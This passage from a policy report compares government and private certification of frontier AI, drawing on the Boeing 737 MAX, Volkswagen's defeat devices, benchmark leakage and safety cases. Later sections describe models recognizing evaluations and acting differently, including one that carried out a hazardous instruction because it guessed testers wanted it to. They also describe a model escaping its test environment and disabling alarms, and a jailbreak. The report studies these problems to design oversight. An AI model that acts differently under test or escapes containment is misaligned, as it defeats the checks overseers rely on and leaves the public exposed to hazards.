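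Fathom at first wanted the whole system to be voluntary. Its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* cites Underwriters Laboratories, which tested consumer products such as smoke alarms and batteries, and predicts that companies would seek certification for the market advantage. By June 2026 Fathom had changed its position on the most serious risks. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for mandatory assessment of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. For other harms to people and property, Fathom would keep certification voluntary and rely on incentives such as easier access to insurance.

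The division makes sense. A voluntary seal helps customers choose between products, but the developer most likely to fail an assessment is also most likely to skip it. If that developer's model could help someone start an epidemic, the risk extends beyond its customers.

Fathom concedes that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary tier better than the mandatory one, and leaves open whether there should be a single IVO. This weakens the link to Hadfield's theory, in which competition is supposed to produce better methods. A single mandatory IVO would have a monopoly, as a government agency does, but would not be directly answerable to voters.

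### The case for government evaluators

Representative Jacobs said "No industry gets to police itself" when her office released the outline of the SAFE AI Act. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for binding standards set by government, not by AI companies. Both arguments oppose self-regulation, and a licensed private certifier could satisfy them. The letter asks for mandatory, independent audits but doesn't say that the auditors should be public employees.

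In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology of a framework that OpenAI published in June, Khan (2026) suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be both faster and more independent than a private certification industry built from scratch. A regulatory market makes most sense when there are too many companies for an agency to handle, which is not yet the case.

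The government also holds knowledge that private firms lack. To judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is dangerous, an evaluator may need to know secret facts. Khan notes that agencies have classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, but the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to apply them to AI do not yet exist in usable form. The government also lacks guaranteed access to the models, the newest testing methods and the developers' talent.

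CAISI is the obvious candidate for the job. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares it with IVOs and finds serious drawbacks in both. The main differences are these:

| | CAISI or other government evaluators | Private certifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | CAISI already tests models but has too few people | The industry is small, and no federal licensing system exists |
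| Pay | Federal scales hold most salaries below $200,000 a year | Can pay market rates |
| Budget | $15 million a year; several proposals would raise it to $100 million | Fees from developers, plus investors or donors |
| Speed | Formal rules can take years | Can change methods without a formal rulemaking, but must first get a licence |
| Legal powers | Relies on voluntary cooperation today; SAFE would give it access, and let Commerce block a release | Under FRONTIER, could demand access and report danger, but not block a release |

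### What CAISI could do with its budget

FRONTIER's top tier starts at about $3.3 billion a year in AI spending. CAISI's $15 million is less than 0.5% of that, and comes to $3 million per developer if divided among five. If an evaluator costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overhead, $15 million would pay for 60 evaluators and leave nothing for computing.

The June House draft would have authorized $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has called for the same amount, and Sexton considers it the minimum whether or not Congress chooses IVOs. On the same assumptions, $100 million would pay for 400 people, or for 200 people and $50 million of computing. That seems enough to examine five companies seriously. But an authorization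 only permits spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

Pay is a harder problem, since AI companies offer senior researchers several times the federal maximum, but it may not be decisive. Ball, who is skeptical of a central regulator, acknowledges that by most accounts the American and British AI safety institutes hired able people who wanted to serve the public. A private certifier would face the same competition for talent, with only somewhat more freedom to respond.

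A law requiring government evaluation can become weak in practice if the evaluator is short of staff. OpenAI's June framework would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would let a company go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that the requirement would then apply only to the models CAISI could evaluate in time. If the law instead made companies wait, an understaffed CAISI would delay every release, and companies would soon complain to Congress. Sexton also worries about delay, noting that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act while new models appear every few months.

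CAISI is also legally fragile because it has no basis in statute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in its present form, and a future secretary could reorganize or close it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that the June draft would have put it into statute.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the best-known case of a government agency delegating its certification powers to the industry it regulates. The FAA must approve every new aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but for decades it and its predecessors have relied on people outside the agency for part of the work. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a manufacturer run a unit of its own employees who check designs and approve documents on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays the employees in its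 unit, and they work alongside the engineers whose designs they check. At the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing's unit had more than a thousand people, and the FAA office that supervised it had a few dozen.

The MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017, updated a 1960s design with larger engines mounted further forward. The new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could set it off.

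The FAA gave Boeing more of the certification work as the project went on. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

Boeing had strong reasons to play down MCAS. It had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training to fly the MAX, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if they did. In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee set out what the FAA did not learn:

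- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test, but did not report it to the agency.
- In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because a new function might bring more certification and training work. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed.
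- In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it much more power over the tail. Its technical pilots did not tell the FAA group that set training requirements, and the pilots' manuals left MCAS out.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, the same sequence brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. China and Europe grounded the MAX before the United States did.

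In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. A jury later acquitted the company's former chief technical pilot, the only person to stand trial.

Both sides of the AI debate can cite the Boeing case, but it fits neither argument exactly. Boeing's checkers were its own employees, and in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of responding employees with delegated authority said they had felt undue pressure. The case is therefore stronger evidence against self-certification than against outside certifiers. An independent verification organization (IVO) would at least have other clients and its own managers.

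The case also gives little reason to trust government evaluators. The FAA chose to delegate tasks it had the legal power to keep. After the first crash, the agency itself decided to let the planes keep flying. The House staff also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's specialists on other safety questions at Boeing, including whether debris from an engine failure could cut the MAX's rudder cables.

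Whether this meets Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture is debatable. Aircraft makers had lobbied Congress for more delegation, and a law passed in October 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash, required the FAA to provide it. Boeing also misled the agency, but deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it. The FAA's lack of resources is another part of the explanation. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate hearing that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An agency that depends so heavily on a company's staff has little room to defy the company, even if its officials want to.

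### Delegation after the crashes

Congress kept the system but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the employees who act on its behalf, and must review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating approval of critical safety features. Manufacturers must disclose systems like MCAS, and the FAA can fine those who interfere with the delegated staff.

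The FAA also took back the final inspection and certification of each new MAX, and later of each 787. In January 2024, however, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts, though nobody died. The next month, an expert group created by the 2020 law reported that Boeing employees still doubted they could raise safety concerns without retaliation. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for violations in 2023 and 2024. In one, an employee pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the member had found that the plane did not meet standards.

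Even so, the FAA is returning some of the work to Boeing. It renewed the company's delegation for three years from June 2025. Since late September 2025, Boeing and the FAA have issued the final certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch production more closely.

The arrangement lets the FAA compare results from Boeing's weeks with results from its own, much as a back-check would. No similar check exists for AI yet, but Congress could have CAISI repeat a sample of each IVO's work. Elwell's estimate of 10,000 employees is also a poor guide to the staff needed for AI, because aviation certification covers thousands of parts and many manufacturers, while CAISI would have to examine about five companies.

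### Keeping out rivals

Stigler's theory predicts that established companies will welcome certification if it burdens newcomers more. OpenAI's framework includes a promise not to create unnecessary barriers for startups, but Khan finds nothing in it to enforce the promise. She calls the audits a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches just as it becomes able to compete at the frontier. The effect depends on where a law sets its thresholds and who pays. Under the July version of FRONTIER, only very large developers must hire an IVO, so the expense would fall on businesses that can afford it. Licensing every advanced model before release, as MONITOR proposes, could stop a newcomer much earlier.

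So far, though, the evidence suggests that AI companies put more effort into weakening rules than into raising barriers to entry. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence. The experts mainly feared that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, and advocacy, such as lobbying, in 13. The sample is small, and the study did not measure how often capture happens, but other evidence fits its findings. In June 2023, a month after Altman urged the Senate to license AI, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act. Anthropic's draft bill, which Hashim criticized as too weak, also fits this pattern. Ball, too, thinks technology companies have seldom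 lobbied for rules that keep competitors out.

Companies could still shape certification less visibly, by helping to design the tests. Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI would develop methods with the companies it measures. If a standard test is designed around the largest developers' tools and record-keeping, every other developer must copy them or explain why not. Khan warns that any body free to update its own standards is open to influence from whoever knows the most, and recommends the usual safeguards of public notice, public comment and written reasons.

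Competition among certifiers offers another remedy. Ball imagines certifiers that specialize in startups, or in developers that publish their models' weights, so that a small company would not have to go through a process designed for a large one. But a certifier that specializes in startups would depend on them for income, and competition can make certifiers lenient.

### Releases decided on political grounds

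A government can use its power to block dangerous models against developers it dislikes. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 that effectively suspended access to it worldwide. Sexton reports that no systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 riskier than other models. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety testing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials had prompted the crackdown.

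OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, but the government issued no such order for it. Anthropic's relationship with the Department of War had already broken down, and Sexton asks whether the administration was inclined to punish the company. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed to make the model safe.

None of this proves a political motive. The officials may have sincerely thought the jailbreak was dangerous, and nobody can know how they would have treated a similar report about GPT-5.5. But without published reasons, the public cannot rule out favouritism and would have less reason to trust a certificate from the same government. The episode also complicates the usual complaint that government is slow, because officials acted very quickly once they wanted to. However, they did not do the evaluation that would have justified acting.

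Private IVOs would insulate such decisions from the White House, as their supporters argue, but only in part. Under FRONTIER the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, would still decide whether to stop a model, and the same department would license the IVOs. An administration could pressure a certifier by threatening its licence. Direct evaluation by CAISI would be even more exposed to political pressure. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that under the June draft the Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director. Ball's commission would spread the power more widely. Some members would come from several agencies, and Congress and the President would appoint others. The commission would have no authority to write broad rules.

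Requiring officials to give reasons may matter more than who employs the evaluators. Sexton wants decisions to be temporary, reversible and as public as secrecy allows. The July version of FRONTIER partly meets this standard by setting time limits on emergency orders and requiring written findings. It would also stop officials from using export controls in place of an emergency order. To suspend Fable 5 as an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary would have had to make a preliminary determination that it was one, and a single jailbreak might not have been enough to justify that.

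## Explicit safety rules and how firms game them

A certifier has less room for favouritism when the law sets explicit rules for what counts as a pass, which anyone can check without much judgment. For AI, such a rule could set a maximum score on a named test of dangerous knowledge, attach duties to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, or list outputs that a model must never produce.

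Lawyers distinguish rules from standards, and they use "standard" more narrowly than engineers do. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) defines a rule as prescribing an action in a given circumstance, and a standard as setting a goal while leaving open how to reach it. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a rule, and the requirement that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk is a standard.

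### The case for explicit rules

The economic argument comes from *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992). Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the right answer before any case arises. Standards cost more to use, because every firm has to guess what they require and every adjudicator has to work it out afresh. Firms are also more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

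An explicit rule can cost more to write than a broad duty but less to apply, so whether it saves money depends on how often it is used. Suppose, hypothetically, that the government spends $20 million developing a hazard test with a pass mark, and each use costs $100,000. A broad duty to have adequate safeguards costs only $2 million to write, but each assessment under it costs $1 million. The rule costs $18 million more at the start and saves $900,000 per assessment, so it breaks even after 20 assessments. With five developers assessed every six months, that would take two years. The rule therefore saves money only if the test stays useful for more than two years, which is a long time for an AI test.

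An explicit rule also restrains a certifier that wants to please its client. If the rule allows at most five harmful answers on a test and the model gives 37, the certifier cannot pass the model without lying, and a second assessor can expose the lie by rerunning the test. If the rule instead requires "adequate" safeguards, the certifier can be generous without writing anything demonstrably false.

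### Satisfying a rule and missing its purpose

A developer that knows the test can train its model to pass it without making the model any safer on questions the test leaves out.

A firm can also arrange its affairs to fall just outside a definition. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, describes how British financial firms paid bonuses in shares because national insurance, a tax on wages, did not apply to shares. The government extended the tax to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Firms switched to fine wine, which staff could sell at once but no recognised exchange traded. An AI developer could similarly avoid a rule that applies at 10²⁶ operations by ending a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵.

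Even when a rule clearly applies, a firm may follow only its literal wording. If the rule bans outputs that give complete instructions for making a weapon, a firm whose model gives the same information in pieces, over several answers, has arguably complied.

McBarnet calls this creative compliance, which means following the letter of the law while defeating the policy behind it. The fine wine is one of her examples. Creative compliance appeals to firms partly because they can say they have done nothing illegal. Even if a court later disagrees, the firm usually escapes the penalties and disgrace of fraud because it had a legal argument.

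### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart stated the general problem in 1975 while writing about British monetary policy. An observed statistical regularity, he wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known, looser version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Goodhart's wording is more useful because it identifies what breaks down, namely the relationship between the measure and the thing people care about. Among models that nobody has trained for a hazard test, a low score may well correlate with a low rate of harm. Once developers need a low score to release a model, they look for the easiest way to get one, which may not reduce the rate of harm. The law describes a tendency, so the measure can still work as a target if real improvement is easier than gaming.

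Suppose a rule allows a model to give harmful answers to at most five of 500 published prompts. A developer's model fails, so the developer trains it on those prompts and tries again. The numbers are invented.

| | 500 published prompts | 500 unseen prompts of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers before training | 40 (8%) | 40 (8%) |
| Harmful answers after training | 2 (0.4%) | 37 (7.4%) |

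The model now passes easily. If users send it a million requests like these, it will give about 74,000 harmful answers, down from 80,000. Anyone who relied on the certificate would have expected at most 10,000.

Publishing more prompts would not help if the developer trained on those as well. *RefusalBench* (2025) contains a proof that a fixed test becomes unreliable once enough of it has leaked into training, however long the test is. In the example, the leak has opened a gap of 7 percentage points between the test result and the true rate. By the paper's formula, the chance that a test of *n* prompts is wrong by more than 2 points is at least

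1 − 2*e*^(−2*n*(0.07 − 0.02)²).

That is about 84 percent for 500 prompts and nearly 100 percent for 5,000. Lengthening the test makes the wrong answer more likely here, although it normally reduces chance errors.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen did something similar with about 590,000 diesel vehicles it sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. Their software detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, some of the vehicles emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

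The software could detect the test because the procedure was fixed and public. It monitored steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's finding that these inputs "precisely track" the federal procedure. *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016) explains that on cars with larger engines, a timer kept the exhaust clean for about as long as the test took and then switched to a dirtier mode.

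This was fraud in the United States, where the law bans such "defeat devices" and requires manufacturers to list and justify any control that weakens the emissions system. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

In Europe, Volkswagen tried an argument closer to creative compliance. European law banned defeat devices in almost the same words as American law, but it had no detailed procedure for disclosing and justifying the software. Volkswagen's witnesses told a British parliamentary committee that the law did not forbid a car from recognizing a test. They also said that exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine, was not part of the emissions control system, although it was the main way of controlling nitrogen oxides on most of the cars in question.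 Muncrief and her co-authors regard the two legal definitions of a defeat device as practically identical, so the argument depended on a term that European law had defined badly.

Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. The official test had not exposed the software. A week after the EPA accused Volkswagen in September 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015) told manufacturers to expect extra tests under any driving conditions that might reasonably occur in normal use.

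### Leaked tests and models that recognize them

AI test questions often leak into training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20 widely used tests, or benchmarks. Some base models, which developers later refine, could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. In an experiment reported in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), adding six benchmarks to a small model's training data raised its average score on them by about 11 percentage points.

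*Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that test material is likely to leak into training data even when developers act in good faith. It adds that a popular benchmark becomes less informative even without leaks, because researchers keep the methods that happen to do well on it. A company that builds on another developer's base model may also inherit leaked answers unknowingly. A certifier who finds that a model was trained on test material therefore has grounds to discard the result, but needs more evidence before accusing anyone of cheating.

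These benchmarks mostly measure ability, and developers want high scores on them. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a developer wants a low score, so leaked answers would make its model look worse. The developer would instead be tempted to train the model to fail the test's specific questions while keeping the underlying knowledge. The contamination findings apply more directly to tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, since a developer can train it to refuse exactly the requests on the test.

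A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Earlier research concentrated on the leading companies' systems, but *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found this ability among 37 openly available models too. It is less clear whether the ability changes how safely models act. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, found that three open models acted unsafely less often when their written reasoning showed that they suspected a test. One of them acted unsafely 24 percent of the time when it suspected a test and 39 percent of the time when it didn't. The suspicion itself may have little effect, since an obviously staged scene could both arouse suspicion and make the hazard easier to spot. The paper reports no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model guessed that it was being tested, decided that the evaluators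 probably wanted it to carry out a hazardous instruction, and did so.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. A ban on AI defeat devices would therefore miss many cases if it required proof of deliberate design.

### Why training compute is a weakening proxy

A threshold on training compute becomes less accurate over time even if nobody tries to evade it. Lawmakers use compute because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But Pasfield (2025) points out in *Powering LLM Regulation through Data* that better data and model designs now raise performance without more compute. If such advances halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model trained today at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could be matched in three years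 with 1.25 × 10²⁵, an eighth of the threshold.

Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and ability. A company can train a small model on a large model's answers and reproduce much of its ability with a fraction of the computing power. Models also do better on hard problems when they use more computing power while answering, which a training threshold does not count. Size is also a poor guide to some dangers. Guha and colleagues note that small specialized models can predict new toxic compounds as well as large language models can.

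Firms could also evade the rules deliberately. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) cites earlier work on how companies could use federated learning to get around compute thresholds. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model on their own machines, so a regulator has to decide whose computing operations to add together.

Compute is still easy to measure, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. Pasfield accepts that a compute threshold could trigger registration and transparency duties, provided that it changes over time, but rejects it as a measure of a model's risk. That seems right, because compute can help decide which developers a certifier examines, even though it is weak evidence of whether a model should pass.

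### Detailed rules in nursing homes

A certifier has little discretion when it applies one test with a pass mark, but may have a great deal when it applies several hundred rules. Braithwaite and Braithwaite drew this conclusion from the regulation of nursing homes. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards, including vague aims such as a "homelike environment". The United States had more than 500 federal requirements by 1986, and many states added their own.

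Australian nursing home inspectors disagreed much less than the researchers had expected. The researchers sent an independent rater into 50 homes alongside the government team and compared the ratings before the two sides had conferred. The rater and the team agreed 88 percent of the time on "homelike environment." American inspectors were less consistent. In a study of 20 homes, state and federal teams recorded 437 failings in all, and only 8 percent appeared on both lists. In Tennessee, a second team cited only a quarter of the regulations that the first team had cited.

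These figures exaggerate the difference. The Australian percentage includes cases where both sides thought a home had passed, while the American ones count only failings. Two American inspectors could also see the same problem and record it under different rules. Another American study found 58 percent agreement on failings, and the Braithwaites concede that their hypothesis "may simply not be true".

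Their observations from 103 inspections are probably better evidence. American inspectors could not keep so many rules in mind. They forgot some entirely, and chose among overlapping ones according to how severely they wanted to treat the home. Managers, in turn, learned how inspections worked. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. The managers' attitude was "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." Some also kept records that matched the inspectors' forms regardless of what the care was like, so documentation requirements can be gamed too.

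The broad standards also had a drawback, because inspectors can agree with one another and all be wrong. American inspectors followed a set procedure for checking medication and often found error rates of 10 percent or more, which Australian inspectors missed. Sheehy (2019), in *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*, reports that 45 of the 72 Australian homes run by one company, Bupa, failed health and safety standards. Australia had replaced the 1987 standards by then, so this is weak evidence against them.

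For AI, the comparison supports using a few explicit tests for hazards that assessors can measure well, within a broader review that lets the certifier investigate anything that looks wrong. A long checklist would be the worst choice, because it would give the developer a list of targets and still let a friendly certifier choose which items to take seriously.

### Secret, changing and random tests

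Pasfield suggests publishing a practice set of questions and keeping the certification test hidden. In the worked example, a hidden test would have revealed about 37 harmful answers, while the published one revealed two. But *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted tests can enter training data indirectly, for instance when one model is trained on another's output. And if the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can read the questions as they arrive, so the certifier would have to run the model elsewhere or use each question only once. A hidden test also removes some of the predictability that makes explicit rules attractive, because a developer can't be sure beforehand whether it will pass.

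Certifiers can also generate new questions for each assessment. *RefusalBench* does this by altering source material in ways that have a known correct response, such as adding a contradiction that should make the model decline to answer. A developer could still train on the general pattern. Results also become harder to compare from year to year, since a limit of 1 percent is stricter when the questions are harder.

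Drawing 500 prompts at random from a very large pool makes it pointless to prepare for particular ones, but it also makes the result depend partly on luck. If the limit is five harmful answers, a model that gives harmful answers 0.8 percent of the time would fail about one test in five, and a model that gives them 1.5 percent of the time would pass about one in four. If the second model's developer could take the test five times with fresh prompts, it would have about a 75 percent chance of passing at least once. Such a rule needs a limit on retakes and a much larger sample. With 5,000 prompts and a limit of 50 harmful answers, the first model would fail about 5 percent of the time and the second would hardly ever pass.

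Until 1990, American nursing-home inspectors had to examine random samples of residents. Some quietly added residents whose neglect they had noticed while walking through the home, and others saved work by picking residents with several conditions. Inspectors who followed the procedure sometimes could not examine the worst cases. When testing an AI model, a computer can select prompts at random, but an assessor who finds a weakness by chance should still be free to investigate it.

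A model may still recognize a secret random test as a test. The nearest equivalent to driving Volkswagens on ordinary roads is to examine records of how the model behaves with real users, which are available only after release. Before release, a certifier with access to the model's internal workings might suppress its recognition of the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that researchers can manipulate the relevant signals, but the technique is still experimental.

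Lawmakers could back the explicit rule with a broad principle, for example by voiding any certificate that a developer obtained by training for the test. McBarnet's account of British accounting gives some reason to doubt that this would work. Companies had hidden debts in firms they controlled but that fell just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. When Parliament adopted a broader test of actual control in 1989, companies responded with joint ventures in which two partners each held half and both denied having control. The enforcement panel could also insist that accounts give a "true and fair view", but a decade later it had never used that power against creative compliance. Regulators feared losing in court, and companies kept asking for guidance that turned the principle back into rules. A ban on training for the test would face the same pressures, and a certifier could enforce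 it only by examining the developer's training records.

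## Documentation, records and safety cases

A certifier who suspects that a developer trained its model to do well on the test can check this only in the developer's records. Documentation-based compliance relies on such records throughout, because the developer chooses its own safety measures and must show an outsider that it followed them.

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) give this approach that name because the law governs how firms plan, not what equipment they use or what results they achieve. They think the case for it is strongest where government can neither measure the harm cheaply nor prescribe one remedy, because firms differ or their technology keeps changing. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. There are only a few developers, but their methods change within months, and catastrophes are too rare to count.

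### From meat plants to AI developers

In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture adopted rules of this type for meat and poultry plants, because inspectors who looked at and sniffed carcasses could not detect bacteria. A plant's compliance works roughly as follows:

1. Managers list the hazards at each stage of production, such as bacteria that survive cooking.
2. They pick the points where they can control each hazard and set a limit for each, such as a minimum oven temperature.
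3. They write down how often staff will check the limit and what staff will do if a batch misses it.
4. Staff follow the plan and record each check and correction.
5. Government inspectors review the plan and the records, watch the work and sometimes take their own samples.

For an AI developer, the hazard might be a model that helps someone build a weapon, and the control point might be the decision to release it. The limit would be a threshold in the developer's frontier AI framework, and the records would include test logs and the minutes of the release meeting. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the compliance auditor and the IVO would split the inspectors' job.

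### A safety case for one hazard

A safety case is a firm's argument that the measures in its plan are enough to ensure safety. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

A safety case for the hazard that OpenAI and Anthropic ran into, a model that gets out of its test environment, might start from this claim: "While we test this model's hacking skills from March to June, the chance that it gets out and stays out for more than ten minutes is below 1 in 1,000." A skeleton of the supporting argument, with invented details, could look like this:

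| Supporting claim | Developer's evidence | What an outsider should check |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the model reaches the internet is at most 2 percent | Network settings; a report by engineers who spent three weeks trying to get out | Traffic logs for the whole period, since someone may have changed the settings after the engineers left |
| If it gets out, staff will cut it off within ten minutes at least 96 percent of the time | Results of unannounced drills | Whether the drills covered nights and weekends, and whether the model could disable the alarm |
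| The two safeguards do not share a weakness | A diagram showing separate hardware, accounts and staff | Whether one contractor's mistake could defeat both |

If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.04, or 0.08 percent, just under the limit. But if whatever lets the model out also disables the alarm, the chance could be as high as 2 percent, 20 times the limit. The argument therefore depends on the third claim, which is the hardest to test. In Anthropic's case, a certifier would have missed the contractor's mistake by reading only the network plan, but might have caught it by comparing the plan with the traffic logs.

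### Why records may be harder to game

Suppose a developer skipped a required test before releasing a model on March 10 and wants to claim it ran the test on March 5. It would have to forge a results file, computing logs that show the test running, a bill for the computing time, and minutes of a release meeting where somebody discussed the results. Each extra forgery involves more people. If five employees know and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. With 20 employees, it is about 88 percent.

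The law can also punish someone who falsifies records more easily than someone who games a test. A developer that trains its model on published test questions may never have made a false statement. But an officer who signs a record he knows is false and sends it to a federal agency commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

Records work best for checking facts that leave traces, such as whether a test took place. They can't be used to disprove a developer's opinion that ten minutes is fast enough. Coglianese and Lazer warn that vague duties make it more likely that some inspectors will be captured and interpret ambiguities in the firm's favour. They also point out that a firm is allowed to write the plan mainly because it has special knowledge of its own operations, but that knowledge also lets it leave out hazards that an inspector would never find. One critic they cite thought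 food companies had little reason not to falsify records unless the law protected whistleblowers.

### What planning laws did to pollution

The best evidence that required planning can change what firms do comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) compared manufacturing plants in 14 states that adopted planning laws in the 1990s with plants in states that did not. Among just over 31,000 plants, those subject to the laws cut their total toxic releases by more than the others did and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

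Massachusetts did not require plants to carry out their plans, but in one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 percent of plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. One reason is that some projects saved money. CommonWealth Beacon's *Chemical reaction* describes how the manufacturer Acushnet replaced a toxic solvent that had cost it $20,000 a year with a cheaper water-based cleaner. The company already cared about environmental planning, but its director of environmental affairs credited the law with pushing it further.

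*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2011) helps to gauge the size of the effect, though it covers a broader group of state pollution-prevention programmes. Bui followed 7,157 plants from 1988 to 2003. Average releases were 39 percent lower after a state adopted a programme, but most of that drop had other causes. Bui attributes a fall of about 12 percent to the programmes. Technical help and education produced the clearest reductions. Penalties for failing to report mostly had no effect, except for substances that regulators could easily monitor.

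Both studies rely on releases that the plants reported themselves, so some of the reported improvement may not have been real. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, which draws on Bennear's work among others, concludes that the effect on behaviour may also be hard to sustain, because planning becomes a paperwork exercise for at least some firms. Once managers have dealt with the easy problems, they have less reason to look for others. People in the offshore oil industry use the term "pencil-whipping" for filling in forms that bear little relation to practice.

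AI developers will also find some safety measures that pay for themselves, such as better protection against theft. The measures that matter most for catastrophic risk, such as delaying a release, probably cost them money. A simplified version of Coglianese and Lazer's model shows what happens then. Let *M* be the firm's net gain from carrying out its plan, and let *P* be the penalty it expects for shelving the plan, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that somebody notices. A firm that cares only about money carries out the plan if

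*M* > −*P*.

Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $40 million more than it saves, and the fine for omitting it is $60 million. The developer will adopt the safeguard only if it thinks the chance of being caught without it is above two-thirds. A certifier who reads the developer's plan but never checks whether the developer follows it would have a much lower chance of detecting the omission.

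Stricter enforcement can also discourage a firm from looking for problems. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a firm has a 10 percent chance of discovering a change that would save it $1 million. It also has a 10 percent chance of discovering a change that would benefit only the public, which the regulator would force it to make at a cost of $2 million. On average, searching would lose the firm $100,000, so it would rather not search. The law therefore has to require the search as well as the remedy, and the certifier has to judge whether the firm searched seriously.

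### Inspectors who read only the paperwork

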